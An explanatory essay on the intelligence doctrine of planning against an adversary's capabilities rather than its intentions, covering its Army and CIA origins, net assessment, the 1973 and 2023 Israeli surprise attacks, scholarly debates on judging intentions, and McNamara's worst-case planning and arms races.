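# Planning against an adversary's capabilities rather than its intentions, and net assessment as an alternative

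## What does it mean to plan against capabilities rather than intentions?

Planning against capabilities rather than intentions means preparing for what an adversary can do and giving little weight to guesses about what it means to do. American officers developed this rule of military intelligence and defence planning into a formal doctrine after the First World War, civilian intelligence analysts borrowed it in the early Cold War, and people now apply it to the US-China rivalry over artificial intelligence.

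A capability, in this usage, is a course of action that an adversary is physically able to carry out and that would affect one's own plans. An intention is what the adversary wants or has decided to do. Suppose an enemy army sits on the far bank of a river with tanks, artillery and enough bridging equipment for one crossing. Its capabilities are to cross at a northern site, cross at a southern site, or stay where it is and shell the near bank. If its general has decided to cross in the north on Thursday, that is his intention. The defenders can send a scout to count the bridging trucks, but they cannot see the general's decision, which he can reverse on Wednesday night without moving a truck.

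When both sides plan against capabilities, they can end up in what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make other states less safe and lead them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. Even a government that is certain of its neighbour's good intentions today has to allow for a change later, and it cannot credibly promise to stay peaceful itself. So if a state buys tanks purely for defence, its neighbour's planners still have to count them. In his classic article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm and when each expects the other to cooperate. That expectation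 is a belief about intentions, which planners following the capabilities rule are supposed to discount.

### Where the rule came from

Two 1956 articles in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal, discuss where the rule came from and how it spread. Both were classified Secret until the agency released them in 1994, and the journal's editors presented them as personal opinion, not official views.

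Harold Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates* describes the method the U.S. Army taught before it adopted the capabilities rule. An intelligence officer first estimated the enemy's mission, then deduced the moves the enemy might make and how they would affect his own side's options, so a wrong estimate of the mission spoiled the rest of the analysis. According to Kehm, the Army changed its teaching after the First World War because this method brought too much "clairvoyance" into military decisions and all but told officers to guess the enemy's most damaging move and bet the whole plan on it. On his account, the Army adopted the capabilities rule partly to stop officers from betting on the worst case, although people now often combine the rule with worst-case planning.

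Kehm also recalls how instructors argued for the new method. Just before the Second World War, a teacher at the Army's Command and General Staff School settled the argument by citing General von Kluck, who commanded a German army in the 1914 advance on Paris. Von Kluck had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. One case proves little, but it shows a weakness in the older method, since an officer who had read von Kluck's mind perfectly in the morning would have been wrong by the afternoon. Kehm cites no documents for this history. Some support comes from Mike Bigelow, a US Army command historian, who has described *Combat Intelligence*, a book by the Army officer Edwin Schwien. Schwien thought it dangerous to try to work out an enemy's intentions because the signs of them can mislead.

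*Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, by the historian Abbot Smith, describes how civilian analysts adopted the idea of capabilities. When the CIA began producing intelligence for the whole government, it had no doctrine of its own, so it borrowed much from the armed forces, most conspicuously this idea. For a field commander, an enemy capability matters if it affects his mission, which his superiors have set out in a written order. National analysts had no such order, so they changed the definition to cover any foreign course of action that would affect the security interests of the United States. Smith admits that those interests are much harder to define, but he still thought the borrowing worthwhile. Predicting what a nation will do rests partly on "divination, and luck", he writes, while analysts can learn and refine the techniques for setting out what it can do.

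### What the doctrine asked of officers

In the doctrine Kehm describes, the intelligence officer lists the enemy capabilities that could affect the mission. The commander then considers each course of action open to his own side against every capability on the list before he chooses one. The Army's intelligence manual also required the intelligence officer to state which capabilities the enemy was more likely to use, wherever he had evidence to judge, but Kehm says officers too often forgot this.

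The river example, with invented outcomes, illustrates the procedure. Suppose the defenders' supply depot lies behind the southern crossing, so an enemy crossing there would hurt them most.

| Defenders' option | Enemy crosses in the north | Enemy crosses in the south | Enemy stays and shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass troops in the north | Crossing fails | Defenders lose the depot | Heavy casualties |
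| Mass troops in the south | Enemy breaks through | Crossing fails | Heavy casualties |
| Keep a mobile reserve further back | Enemy gains a foothold, then loses it | Enemy gains a foothold, then loses it | Light casualties |

An officer trained in the older method who is convinced that the enemy means to cross in the north looks only at the northern column of the table and masses his troops in the north. A commander who follows the capabilities doctrine reads the whole table. He will probably keep a reserve, though the doctrine does not require it. Kehm says the commander should look for the most effective way to accomplish the mission, which may differ from the most certain way, since the most certain course can also be the bloodiest. If several prisoners independently report orders for a northern crossing, the commander can give the northern column more weight without ignoring the others.

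Kehm was answering a critic, Colonel Sanford Kirtland, who had written a thesis on the subject at the Air War College in 1954. Kirtland argued that only a side with far more force than its enemy can safely base its decisions on capabilities alone. Kehm replied that the method works for the weaker side too, because it still points to the least bad option even when the picture is discouraging. Kirtland also argued that the doctrine leaves out capabilities the enemy will acquire between the estimate and the battle. Kehm had the stronger argument here, because the doctrine had always concerned what the enemy could do at the time of the planned action. The intelligence officer therefore has to keep revising his list of enemy capabilities. In September 1943, Allied officers planning the Normandy landings credited the Germans with a range of possible responses. By June 1944 that range had shrunk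 far more than they could have predicted, because Italy had left the war and Germany had committed forces elsewhere.

The role of likelihood in the estimate remained disputed for decades. In the 1990s the Army's manuals told intelligence officers to report both what the enemy could do and its most likely course of action. Major Forrest Davis, in *Predictive Intelligence*, called this straddling a fence and wanted the Army to drop the "most likely" judgement from deliberate planning altogether. He argued that a commander who places his main effort where his staff predicts an attack takes on risk and gets only an illusion of certainty. His version of the rule is stricter than the one Kehm described, in which officers stated likelihoods when the evidence allowed it.

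### Why preparing for the worst is a judgement about intentions

Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous thing an adversary might plausibly have or do, however likely it is. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, later gave the idea its best-known form when he spoke of planning nuclear forces against a "worst plausible case". Planners can easily slip into worst-case planning while claiming to follow the capabilities doctrine. Kehm quotes an officer, later a general, who taught his subordinates to choose whatever gave them the best chance against the enemy's "most dangerous capability".

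Kehm replies that an officer who prepares only for the enemy's most dangerous capability is assuming that the enemy will use it. The officer is therefore estimating intentions again, without evidence and without noticing. In the river example, he masses his troops in the south because a southern crossing would do the most damage. If the enemy crosses in the north, it breaks through. Like the officer who was sure of a northern attack, he has planned for only one column of the table.

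A defender of worst-case planning could fairly answer Kehm that he is insuring against the largest loss without predicting it, as someone can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. This defence is strongest when the preparation uses few resources and takes nothing away from other defences. But preparing for the enemy's most harmful move can leave the planner exposed to every other move. A commander who wanted to limit his largest possible loss would instead compare the worst outcome of each of his own options, and in the table that comparison favours the reserve. Where troops or money are scarce, committing them to one danger assumes that it matters more than the rest, and that assumption is partly a prediction about what the enemy will choose.

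Judgements about intentions also enter earlier, when analysts list a country's capabilities. Smith points out that any important country can do a vast number of things that would affect American security, far too many for a readable document, so analysts leave most of them out. They drop some because the effect would be trivial and others because they think the country will not do them. On the second reason, Smith openly disagrees with military teaching, which discouraged leaving out any enemy capability as improbable. Britain could have conquered Iceland in the 1950s, and this would have harmed American interests, but no estimate mentioned it because the conquest would have served no British purpose that Smith knew of. Analysts also left out the Soviet Union's ability to give up its satellite states and retire into isolation.

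Smith recognized that such exclusions can be badly wrong. Few people, he noted, would have thought beforehand that Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, could turn against Stalin, or that the United States could abandon isolationism. He therefore advised analysts to treat everything a country is physically able to do as a capability, and to reject many capabilities as improbable but none as impossible. He also kept a few very unlikely capabilities in the estimates because the stakes were high. For example, no estimate on the Soviet Union would have left out its ability to wage general war with the United States, even though Soviet leaders had every reason to avoid one.

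An anonymous reviewer of Kirtland's thesis warned, in the same issue of the CIA journal, that an analyst might believe he was handling fairly solid, scientific data about capabilities when he was really working from speculative premises about intentions, and might claim more certainty than he had. To make judgements about intentions explicit, Kehm proposed adding a paragraph headed "enemy intentions" to the standard forms that intelligence officers and commanders filled in. The writer would either state the evidence that the enemy meant to use a particular capability or say that he had no reliable indications. Kehm thought the Army had probably gone too far in playing down intentions, but he considered relying on them entirely to be worse. He also claimed that a government's intentions are easier to judge than a single commander's, because past conduct, economic conditions and domestic politics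 visibly shape them. Smith's examples of nations that surprised everyone make that claim hard to accept without qualification.

### Gross and net capability

A list of capabilities can also mislead for reasons unrelated to motives. Smith distinguishes gross capability, which is what an adversary could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which is what it could achieve against the opposition it would meet. He takes his examples from the estimates of his day. The statement that the Chinese Communists could send and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina is gross because it leaves out whether the United States or anyone else could stop them. The statement that the Soviet Union could launch general war is also gross because it leaves open whether doing so would be suicidal. His examples of net estimates are that Israel, with an army of 49,000, could defeat any of its immediate neighbours,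 and that the Chinese Communists could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed them.

Gross and net capabilities can change independently. If the United States and the Soviet Union grow stronger in the same proportion, each country's gross capability rises but its net capability stays the same. If the Soviet Union weakens while the United States does not change, American net capability rises but American gross capability stays the same. A reader who mistakes a gross figure for a net one can therefore see growing danger when the balance has not changed. Smith found official sentences that made this mistake easy. One estimate described Soviet forces as capable of "overrunning continental Europe" within a relatively short period, without making clear whether they could do so against Western resistance or only had enough men and transport to spread across an undefended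 continent.

Smith argued that policy-makers needed the net figure and that their analysts were not providing it on the most important question of the time. Net capability depends on both sides, so estimating it requires knowing one's own forces and plans. Intelligence agencies had no access to American war plans, and military authorities objected when civilians tried to "G-2 our own policy" (G-2 is the Army's name for its intelligence staff). As a result, no national estimate described how Soviet forces would probably fare against the defence they would meet in Western Europe, and officials sometimes had to improvise an answer. In 1973 the Pentagon created the Office of Net Assessment, a permanent office for such comparisons.

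Kehm disliked the terms "gross" and "net" capability. Gross capability, he objected, means capability in a vacuum, and without opposition the Soviets could do almost anything. He held that every capability is net, because it exists only under particular conditions. The Soviet ability to stir up a war in Thailand, for example, depended on whether Burma and the members of the Southeast Asian alliance supported Thailand. He preferred to speak of "basic" capabilities, such as the number of bombers a country could build by 1959. He wanted intelligence officers and planners to work out in joint war games what the country could accomplish with them.

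Much of Smith and Kehm's disagreement is about words, and both wanted policy-makers to have the same product. But they contradict each other on one question of fact. Smith says that military officers normally reported capabilities without regard to countermeasures, while Kehm says that military capabilities were always net. The official definition that Smith reproduces somewhat supports him, because it lists time, space, weather, terrain and the strength and disposition of enemy forces as factors to consider but does not name friendly forces. Kehm's warning is still useful, because a net capability changes with each assumption about who will resist and how.

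### The capabilities-based planning of 2001

Planning against capabilities is often confused with a later Pentagon policy of a similar name. The 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, part of the Department of Defense's periodic review of American military strategy, announced a "capabilities-based" approach. It argued that the United States could not know which countries or groups would threaten it decades ahead, but could anticipate the means an adversary might use. Planners would therefore concentrate more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where a war might occur.

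Kehm and Smith were writing about estimates of a particular enemy, made so that a commander or a president could choose what to do. The 2001 policy instead concerned which forces to build for the distant future, and it named no enemy. Planners cannot work out a net capability without knowing who would be opposing whom, and where.

The change had a reasonable motive. According to *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), an Air & Space Forces Association editorial sympathetic to the policy, American planners had spent forty years preparing for specific enemies in specific places, first the Soviet Union and then regional powers, and were repeatedly surprised. At Dick Cheney's 1989 Senate confirmation hearing for Secretary of Defense, nobody mentioned Iraq as a threat, and Iraq invaded Kuwait the following year. In the war that followed, Cheney made good use of weapons that an earlier Pentagon had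 started for general reasons, such as the F-117 stealth fighter.

Critics thought the policy replaced one blind spot with another. Michael Pietrucha, writing for USNI News, complained that planners had stopped studying the culture, geography and strategy of real opponents and had turned to technology instead. David Johnson, a retired Army colonel at the research organisation RAND, is gentler in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I* (2022). He considers the policy unavoidable after the Soviet collapse, when no comparable enemy existed. But he describes how, because an unnamed future enemy might have any weapon, no American weapon was ever good enough and each new programme justified another. Planners had no gap to measure, so the only possible answers were "longer range" and "more weapons". In Johnson's example, a missile with a range of a thousand miles could hit Moscow from NATO territory,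 and Russian leaders might well treat it as a strategic threat, but the same missile fired from Guam towards China would fall into the Pacific.

By 2009, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates had moved planning back towards particular countries and current wars, and the Association's editorial argued for a mixture of both methods. Johnson wants to go further, now that the United States has named China and Russia as the powers it must deter. He would have the Pentagon define each military problem by a place, an adversary and that adversary's capabilities. This is close to Kehm's view in 1956 that a capability means something only under stated circumstances.

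## Why do planners distrust estimates of intentions?

Planners who follow the capabilities rule distrust estimates of intentions for four reasons. Governments can change their minds faster than anyone can build an army. They keep their real plans secret, and they can pretend to be more peaceful or more warlike than they are. Analysts also tend to interpret a rival's conduct as confirming what they already expect. Defenders of the rule can point to two surprise attacks on Israel, by Egypt and Syria in October 1973 and by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, in October 2023. Both times Israeli intelligence had ample evidence of preparations for an attack but judged one unlikely.

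### The case for distrust

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it plans to do. He summarized his reasons in a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

Rosato considers change over time the most serious difficulty. New leaders come to power with new ideas, and existing leaders reconsider their goals when the balance of power shifts or a new technology appears. A state's past conduct is a good guide to its intentions only while the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances, and those conditions seldom last. Forces take years to build, so a government that disarms because its neighbour is friendly may not have time to rearm when the neighbour's policy changes.

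Secrecy makes present intentions hard to learn. Even in an open democracy like the United States, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them if pressed. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination in Europe. Analysts judging a current rival lack such archives and can hardly expect to do better.

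Governments also have reasons to mislead others about their intentions. An aggressor gains by looking harmless, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to deter attack. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia six months later. Keren Yarhi-Milo's study of how governments judge their adversaries, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), shows that Chamberlain used his personal impressions of Hitler to argue against cabinet colleagues who pointed to Hitler's broken promises.

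Officials can misjudge a rival's intentions even when nobody is lying. Yarhi-Milo draws on psychology to explain why an official who already thinks a rival is hostile will tend to dismiss a conciliatory act as a trick or a result of economic weakness. An official who thinks the rival is harmless will dismiss threatening acts just as easily. More evidence may not help either of them, because each interprets it to fit what he already believes.

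### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli government's inquiry, found in its interim report that Israeli military intelligence had received numerous warnings in the preceding days. Its analysts knew that the size and arrangement of the enemy forces along the front lines were unprecedented, but they explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years.

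The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes an Israeli intelligence assessment of 2 October, which reported that a major Syrian attack on the Golan Heights was expected and that Syria had trained for it all year. The assessment discounted the danger on the grounds that the Syrians knew they were too weak, especially in the air, to succeed alone. A junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, also argued in two reports that the Egyptian exercises along the Suez Canal disguised preparations for an all-out assault.

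Senior analysts rejected such warnings because of a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who headed intelligence research, applied the theory at a meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir on 3 October. According to *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), an English version of the commission's findings, he said that war seemed unlikely because Egypt and Syria had not changed their view of the balance of forces in Sinai. Nobody present disagreed. Meir put the matter on the agenda for the cabinet meeting of 7 October, but the war began on 6 October.

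The commission also blamed an assurance by the director of military intelligence, Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, that he could give the army enough notice of an all-out attack to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The army built its defence plans on this assurance, which the commission found groundless, and had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts on their own. Zeira gave his warning at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, and he expected the war to start at six in the evening, four hours later than it did.

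The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar. Its criticism of Elazar comes close to stating the capabilities rule. It said that, given the forces facing Israel, he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and a large one by Friday 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

However, analysts had derived the conception from a capability, not only from a guess about what Arab leaders wanted. They reasoned that Egypt lacked the aircraft to win and therefore would not fight. Israel did win the war, though the commission called its losses "heavy and irreplaceable". The analysts' worst mistake was to assume that an enemy attacks only when it expects to win. They were also too confident about the fighting itself. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that military intelligence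 was so sure Egypt and Syria would be easily defeated that it reprimanded an officer who predicted a Syrian attack.

Kehm's doctrine would have helped here, because a commander following it would prepare for a canal crossing whether or not the crossing made sense for Egypt. But it would have been expensive. Israel relies on reservists who have civilian jobs, so it cannot mobilize every time its neighbours are able to attack. In practice it has to call them up when an attack looks more likely than usual, which requires some judgement about intentions.

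### October 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, later investigated its own failure. According to Michigan Public (2025), the agency had learned as early as 2018 of a Hamas plan to invade but had not considered it a realistic threat.

*Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) describes warnings that Israeli officials received before the Hamas attack. Almost a year beforehand, they had a copy of the attack plan, which they called "Jericho Walls", but dismissed it as an aspiration. In the summer of 2023, young women conscripts who watched the Gaza border through cameras reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on border posts and on mock-ups of Israeli tanks. Senior officers decided that the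 training was meant to keep up the fighters' skills and morale. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned senior intelligence officers by e-mail that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". In the same message, reproduced by IDA, an American defence research institute, the sergeant wrote that Hamas was determined to carry the plan out.

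The Israeli military's summary of its own investigation into the October 7 attack, published in February 2025, can be read as an ideal case for the capabilities rule. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, the investigation found that analysts had focused on Hamas's intentions instead of its capabilities, and had believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. Dawn's *Israeli military admits ‘total failure’ on Oct 7* (2025) reports that the military had thought it could weaken Hamas's motive for war, mainly by improving living conditions in Gaza.

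The investigation also found that the military had badly underestimated Hamas's capabilities. In the summary quoted in CBS News' *Israel's army underestimated Hamas' capabilities before Oct. 7 attack*, the military admits that it saw Hamas as a "limited and reactive threat" and assumed it would have early warning of any large offensive. The journalist Amos Harel, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, wrote that the intelligence community did not believe Hamas could send thousands of men through more than 100 crossing points and overcome the Israeli division guarding Gaza.

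The mistakes about capabilities and intentions reinforced each other. Officers who were sure that Hamas wanted quiet saw its training as a way to keep up morale rather than as evidence of a growing ability to invade. Because they thought Hamas could not carry out a mass attack, they had less reason to ask whether it wanted to. Israel National News reports that a committee of military experts under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and concluded that Israeli units had already collected high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if anyone had analysed it properly.

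### What Israel changed afterwards

Turgeman's committee wanted the Israeli army to give priority to readiness for a surprise war, which follows the capabilities rule. It also wanted early warning to be a top priority for the intelligence directorate, so it still expected analysts to detect a decision to attack. The military's own investigators went beyond readiness and called for a shift from managing conflicts to "proactive threat elimination", according to FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank.

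Kehm's doctrine requires only preparing for a threat, which is a different policy from eliminating it. A government that tries to eliminate threats attacks the capability, possibly before the enemy has decided to use it. That may prevent another surprise, but it gives every neighbour with a powerful weapon a reason to fear attack, whatever that neighbour intends.

When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile sites in June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which is evidence of a capability. But he did not justify the attack by capabilities alone. He also claimed that Iran had recently taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons, and he recalled its leaders' threats to destroy Israel. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that American agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear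 weapon, although she called the size of its uranium stock unprecedented for a country without one. She and Netanyahu agreed that the stock was large and differed mainly over what Iran was doing with it.

### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Political scientists disagree about whether better analysis could solve the problem. John Mearsheimer, who developed a theory called offensive realism, argues that states must "assume the worst" about each other's intentions because no higher authority protects them. In his view, a state's power largely determines how aggressive it can or will be. Rosato reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argues that great powers cannot be confident that others are peaceful, so they treat any loss of relative military power as a threat and arm in response. He expects this to produce intense competition between the United States and China,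 whatever either country says.

The main opposing argument, versions of which Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have developed, is that an action reveals a state's intentions when a state with different intentions would be reluctant to take it. Peaceful and aggressive states can make the same promises, but an aggressive state would be reluctant to make a large cut in its forces, so such a cut is some evidence that a state is peaceful. Glaser argues that a build-up can also convince an adversary that the state wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. Glaser and Kydd were among the four scholars who answered Rosato's article in an exchange of letters, *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

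An example with invented numbers shows how a costly action works as evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour is aggressive. The neighbour promises never to attack. Either kind of neighbour would say this, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent. Then the neighbour scraps half its tanks. If a peaceful neighbour would do this four times in ten, and an aggressive one would do it as a trick one time in ten, the chance that the neighbour is aggressive falls to 20 per cent:

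(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

Rosato replies that great powers rarely send such signals, because cutting forces leaves a state vulnerable and may make it look irresolute. Suppose a peaceful neighbour would scrap its tanks one time in twenty and an aggressive neighbour one time in a hundred. A cut would be strong evidence of peaceful aims, but the government will probably never see one. If it sees no cut, it learns almost nothing, since its estimate of the chance that the neighbour is aggressive rises only from 50 to 51 per cent.

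He rejects other possible signals too. States cannot show that they are peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, because governments have failed to agree on which weapons are defensive, as at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Joining an international institution proves little when the institution cannot punish a powerful member for breaking its rules. A shared ideology has not kept the peace either. He counts the Germany of 1914 as a liberal power, and it fought four others in the First World War.

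Rosato argues persuasively that planners cannot be certain of an adversary's intentions, but they rarely need to be. A government will keep a different number of divisions on a border if it thinks the chance of attack is 20 per cent than if it thinks it is 50, and Glaser and Kydd's arguments only require costly actions to shift the estimate by that much. Rosato could answer that when survival is at stake, even a small chance of attack justifies strong defences. That is a good reason to keep some insurance, but a weaker reason to ignore evidence about how large the danger is. Mearsheimer's advice to assume the worst goes further than uncertainty alone can justify, and Kehm's objection to worst-case planning applies to it.

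### How leaders and intelligence agencies judged intentions in practice

Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare three explanations of which evidence governments relied on to judge a rival's intentions. The first is that they looked at its military forces, as Mearsheimer's theory and some versions of the costly-signal argument suggest. The second is that they looked at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that leaders rely on vivid information and personal theories, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the rival's weapons.

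She tested these explanations on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the Reagan administration's views from 1985 to 1988. She drew on more than 30,000 documents and on interviews with former officials. In each case she checked whether judgements of intentions changed when the rival's forces or behaviour changed, and what reasons people gave at the time.

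Under Jimmy Carter, senior officials saw the same Soviet actions and disagreed about what they meant. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had distrusted the Soviet Union from the start and concluded from its involvement in Africa that it had a plan for expansion. In February 1978 he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention military forces. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were only exploiting opportunities, and he held this view even after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter changed his mind after the invasion. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to Carter's feeling that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed a personal understanding reached at their June 1979 summit.

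American intelligence agencies all treated Soviet strategic power as the most important sign of Soviet intentions, and the agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo points out that their reasoning was sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from those estimates.

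British military planners made similar inferences in the 1930s. In April 1938 the Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they thought it unlikely to risk war before then. Germany went to war in September 1939.

In all three cases, civilian leaders judged the rival's long-term aims mainly on evidence other than its arsenal, and some became more trusting over time. Meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped change Reagan's mind, although Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was unmoved by Gorbachev's concessions. These cases count against the claim that states always assume the worst. Reagan and Weinberger's disagreement also helps explain why costly signals work less well than the theory predicts, because two officials can look at the same concession and reach different views of how likely an aggressive state would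 be to make it.

Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the judgements were correct, so her findings cannot show that leaders judge better than agencies. All the observers she studied worked for Western democracies, because too little evidence is available from other governments. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, which may be one reason the military chiefs wrote mostly about weapons.

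### Do the failures support the rule?

The Israeli cases show that a country should not rely for its safety on learning of an enemy's decision in time. In both 1973 and 2023 the army counted on a warning and had no adequate plan for an attack without one. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument for the capabilities rule, because it would hold even if analysts usually judged intentions well, since a single missed decision can be enough for disaster.

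These cases do not show that capabilities are generally easier to judge. Israeli officers misjudged what Hamas could do, and the British chiefs misjudged when Germany could fight. American analysts in the 1950s erred in the other direction. Garthoff recalls in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, apart from about 50 equipped as tankers. Analysts can often count tanks or training camps reliably, but what Smith called net capability is much harder to estimate, and Israel misjudged it in Hamas's case.

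Surprise attacks are also a biased sample. Governments investigate disasters but seldom the many years in which analysts correctly judged that a neighbour would not attack. Without counting those years, one cannot say how often estimates of intentions fail or whether estimates of capabilities fail less.

The people who gave the right warnings also judged intentions. Siman-Tov looked at an exercise and inferred that Egypt meant to attack. The sergeant in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas had practised its plan and was determined to use it. Their superiors saw much the same activity and read it as routine because they had already decided what the enemy wanted. A commander who followed Kehm's doctrine could have prepared for the attack without settling what the enemy intended, but he would still have needed people like the sergeant to tell him when the danger was growing.

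## Does planning for the worst case drive arms races?

In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Robert McNamara said planners deciding the size of US nuclear forces should be "conservative in all our estimates" of an aggressor's capabilities and intentions, and be ready for a "worst plausible case". In the same speech he warned that the two superpowers' preparations were feeding an arms race.

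McNamara's standard of assured destruction required American forces to be able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society. The more damage a planner assumes the attack will do, the more weapons he needs beforehand. By McNamara's figures, the United States already had a wide margin. Four hundred one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its population and half its industry, and the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons.

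McNamara went further than the Army's capabilities doctrine by telling planners to assume a hostile purpose as well. He did not think the Soviet Union was trying to acquire a first-strike capability, meaning the power to destroy so much of America's nuclear force that the United States could not retaliate effectively. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep its retaliatory forces strong enough whatever the Soviets intended.

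Arms control historian Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) reprints McNamara's argument that a nuclear build-up by either side, whatever its intentions, would necessarily trigger a reaction from the other. McNamara said that even "realistically potential actions" would do so. Suppose the Soviet Union starts building a system that might one day shoot down American missiles. New missiles take years to build, so American planners cannot wait to see how well the system works, and they add warheads now. Soviet planners assume the extra warheads could destroy their missiles in their silos, so they build more missiles. Each step looks prudent to the side taking it, even though the first American step responds to a weapon that may never work.

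McNamara had tried this argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. According to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021), his explanation of why missile defences were destabilizing left Kosygin bemused. McNamara's own record was mixed. The San Francisco speech endorsed a limited American missile defence, ostensibly against China, and in December 1962 he had advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it".

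### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how overestimates could feed a race. Two identical rivals each build a force according to the same rule:

F = m + r × k × (rival's force)

Here m is the minimum force a country would want even if its rival had none, and r is the share of the rival's force that it wants to match. The last term, k, is the planner's upper estimate of the rival's force divided by the true figure. An accurate planner has a k of 1, and a planner who prepares for a rival half as strong again as the real one has a k of 1.5. If r × k is below 1, both forces settle at m / (1 − r × k). With m set at 100, the results are:

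| Share of the rival's force each side matches (r) | Accurate estimates (k = 1) | Estimates 50 per cent too high (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Forces settle at 200 | Forces settle at 400 |
| 0.8 | Forces settle at 500 | Forces never settle |

In the top row, suppose each side starts with 100 weapons. With accurate estimates, each wants 100 plus half of the other's 100, so both build up to 150. They then build to 175 and 187.5, and the increases shrink until both stop near 200. If both overestimate the other's force by half, they go from 100 to 175, 231 and 273, and eventually level off near 400. This error doubles both final forces, even though neither side wants to be ahead. In the bottom row, the same error removes the stopping point. The forces go from 100 to 220, 364 and 537, and each increase is a fifth larger than the one before.

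One country's overestimate also leads a rival that estimates correctly to build more. If r is 0.5 and only one country overestimates by half, it settles at 280 weapons and its rival at 240, instead of both stopping at 200. McNamara's advice to Kennedy would have had a stronger effect, because he proposed doubling the whole requirement and not only the estimate of the enemy. If both rivals did that with r at 0.5, each would want 200 weapons plus as many as the other had, and they would never stop building.

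The value of r depends partly on technology, as Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend much less, defence has the advantage, r is small, and both sides can feel safe with modest forces. If it must spend more, r is above 1 and the race has no stopping point, even when both sides estimate perfectly. If planners exaggerate by half, the race has no stopping point once r reaches two-thirds. When r is 0.1, the same exaggeration raises the final forces only from 111 to 118. Jervis added that states can protect themselves without alarming each other if they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, though Rosato doubts that they can.

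With nuclear weapons, r depends on what the weapons are for. A country that wants to be able to destroy its rival's cities after being attacked needs few extra warheads when the rival builds more, because the number of cities stays the same. Jervis therefore argued that when both sides can retaliate, the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage. A country that wants to destroy its rival's missiles, however, needs more weapons whenever the rival adds missiles.

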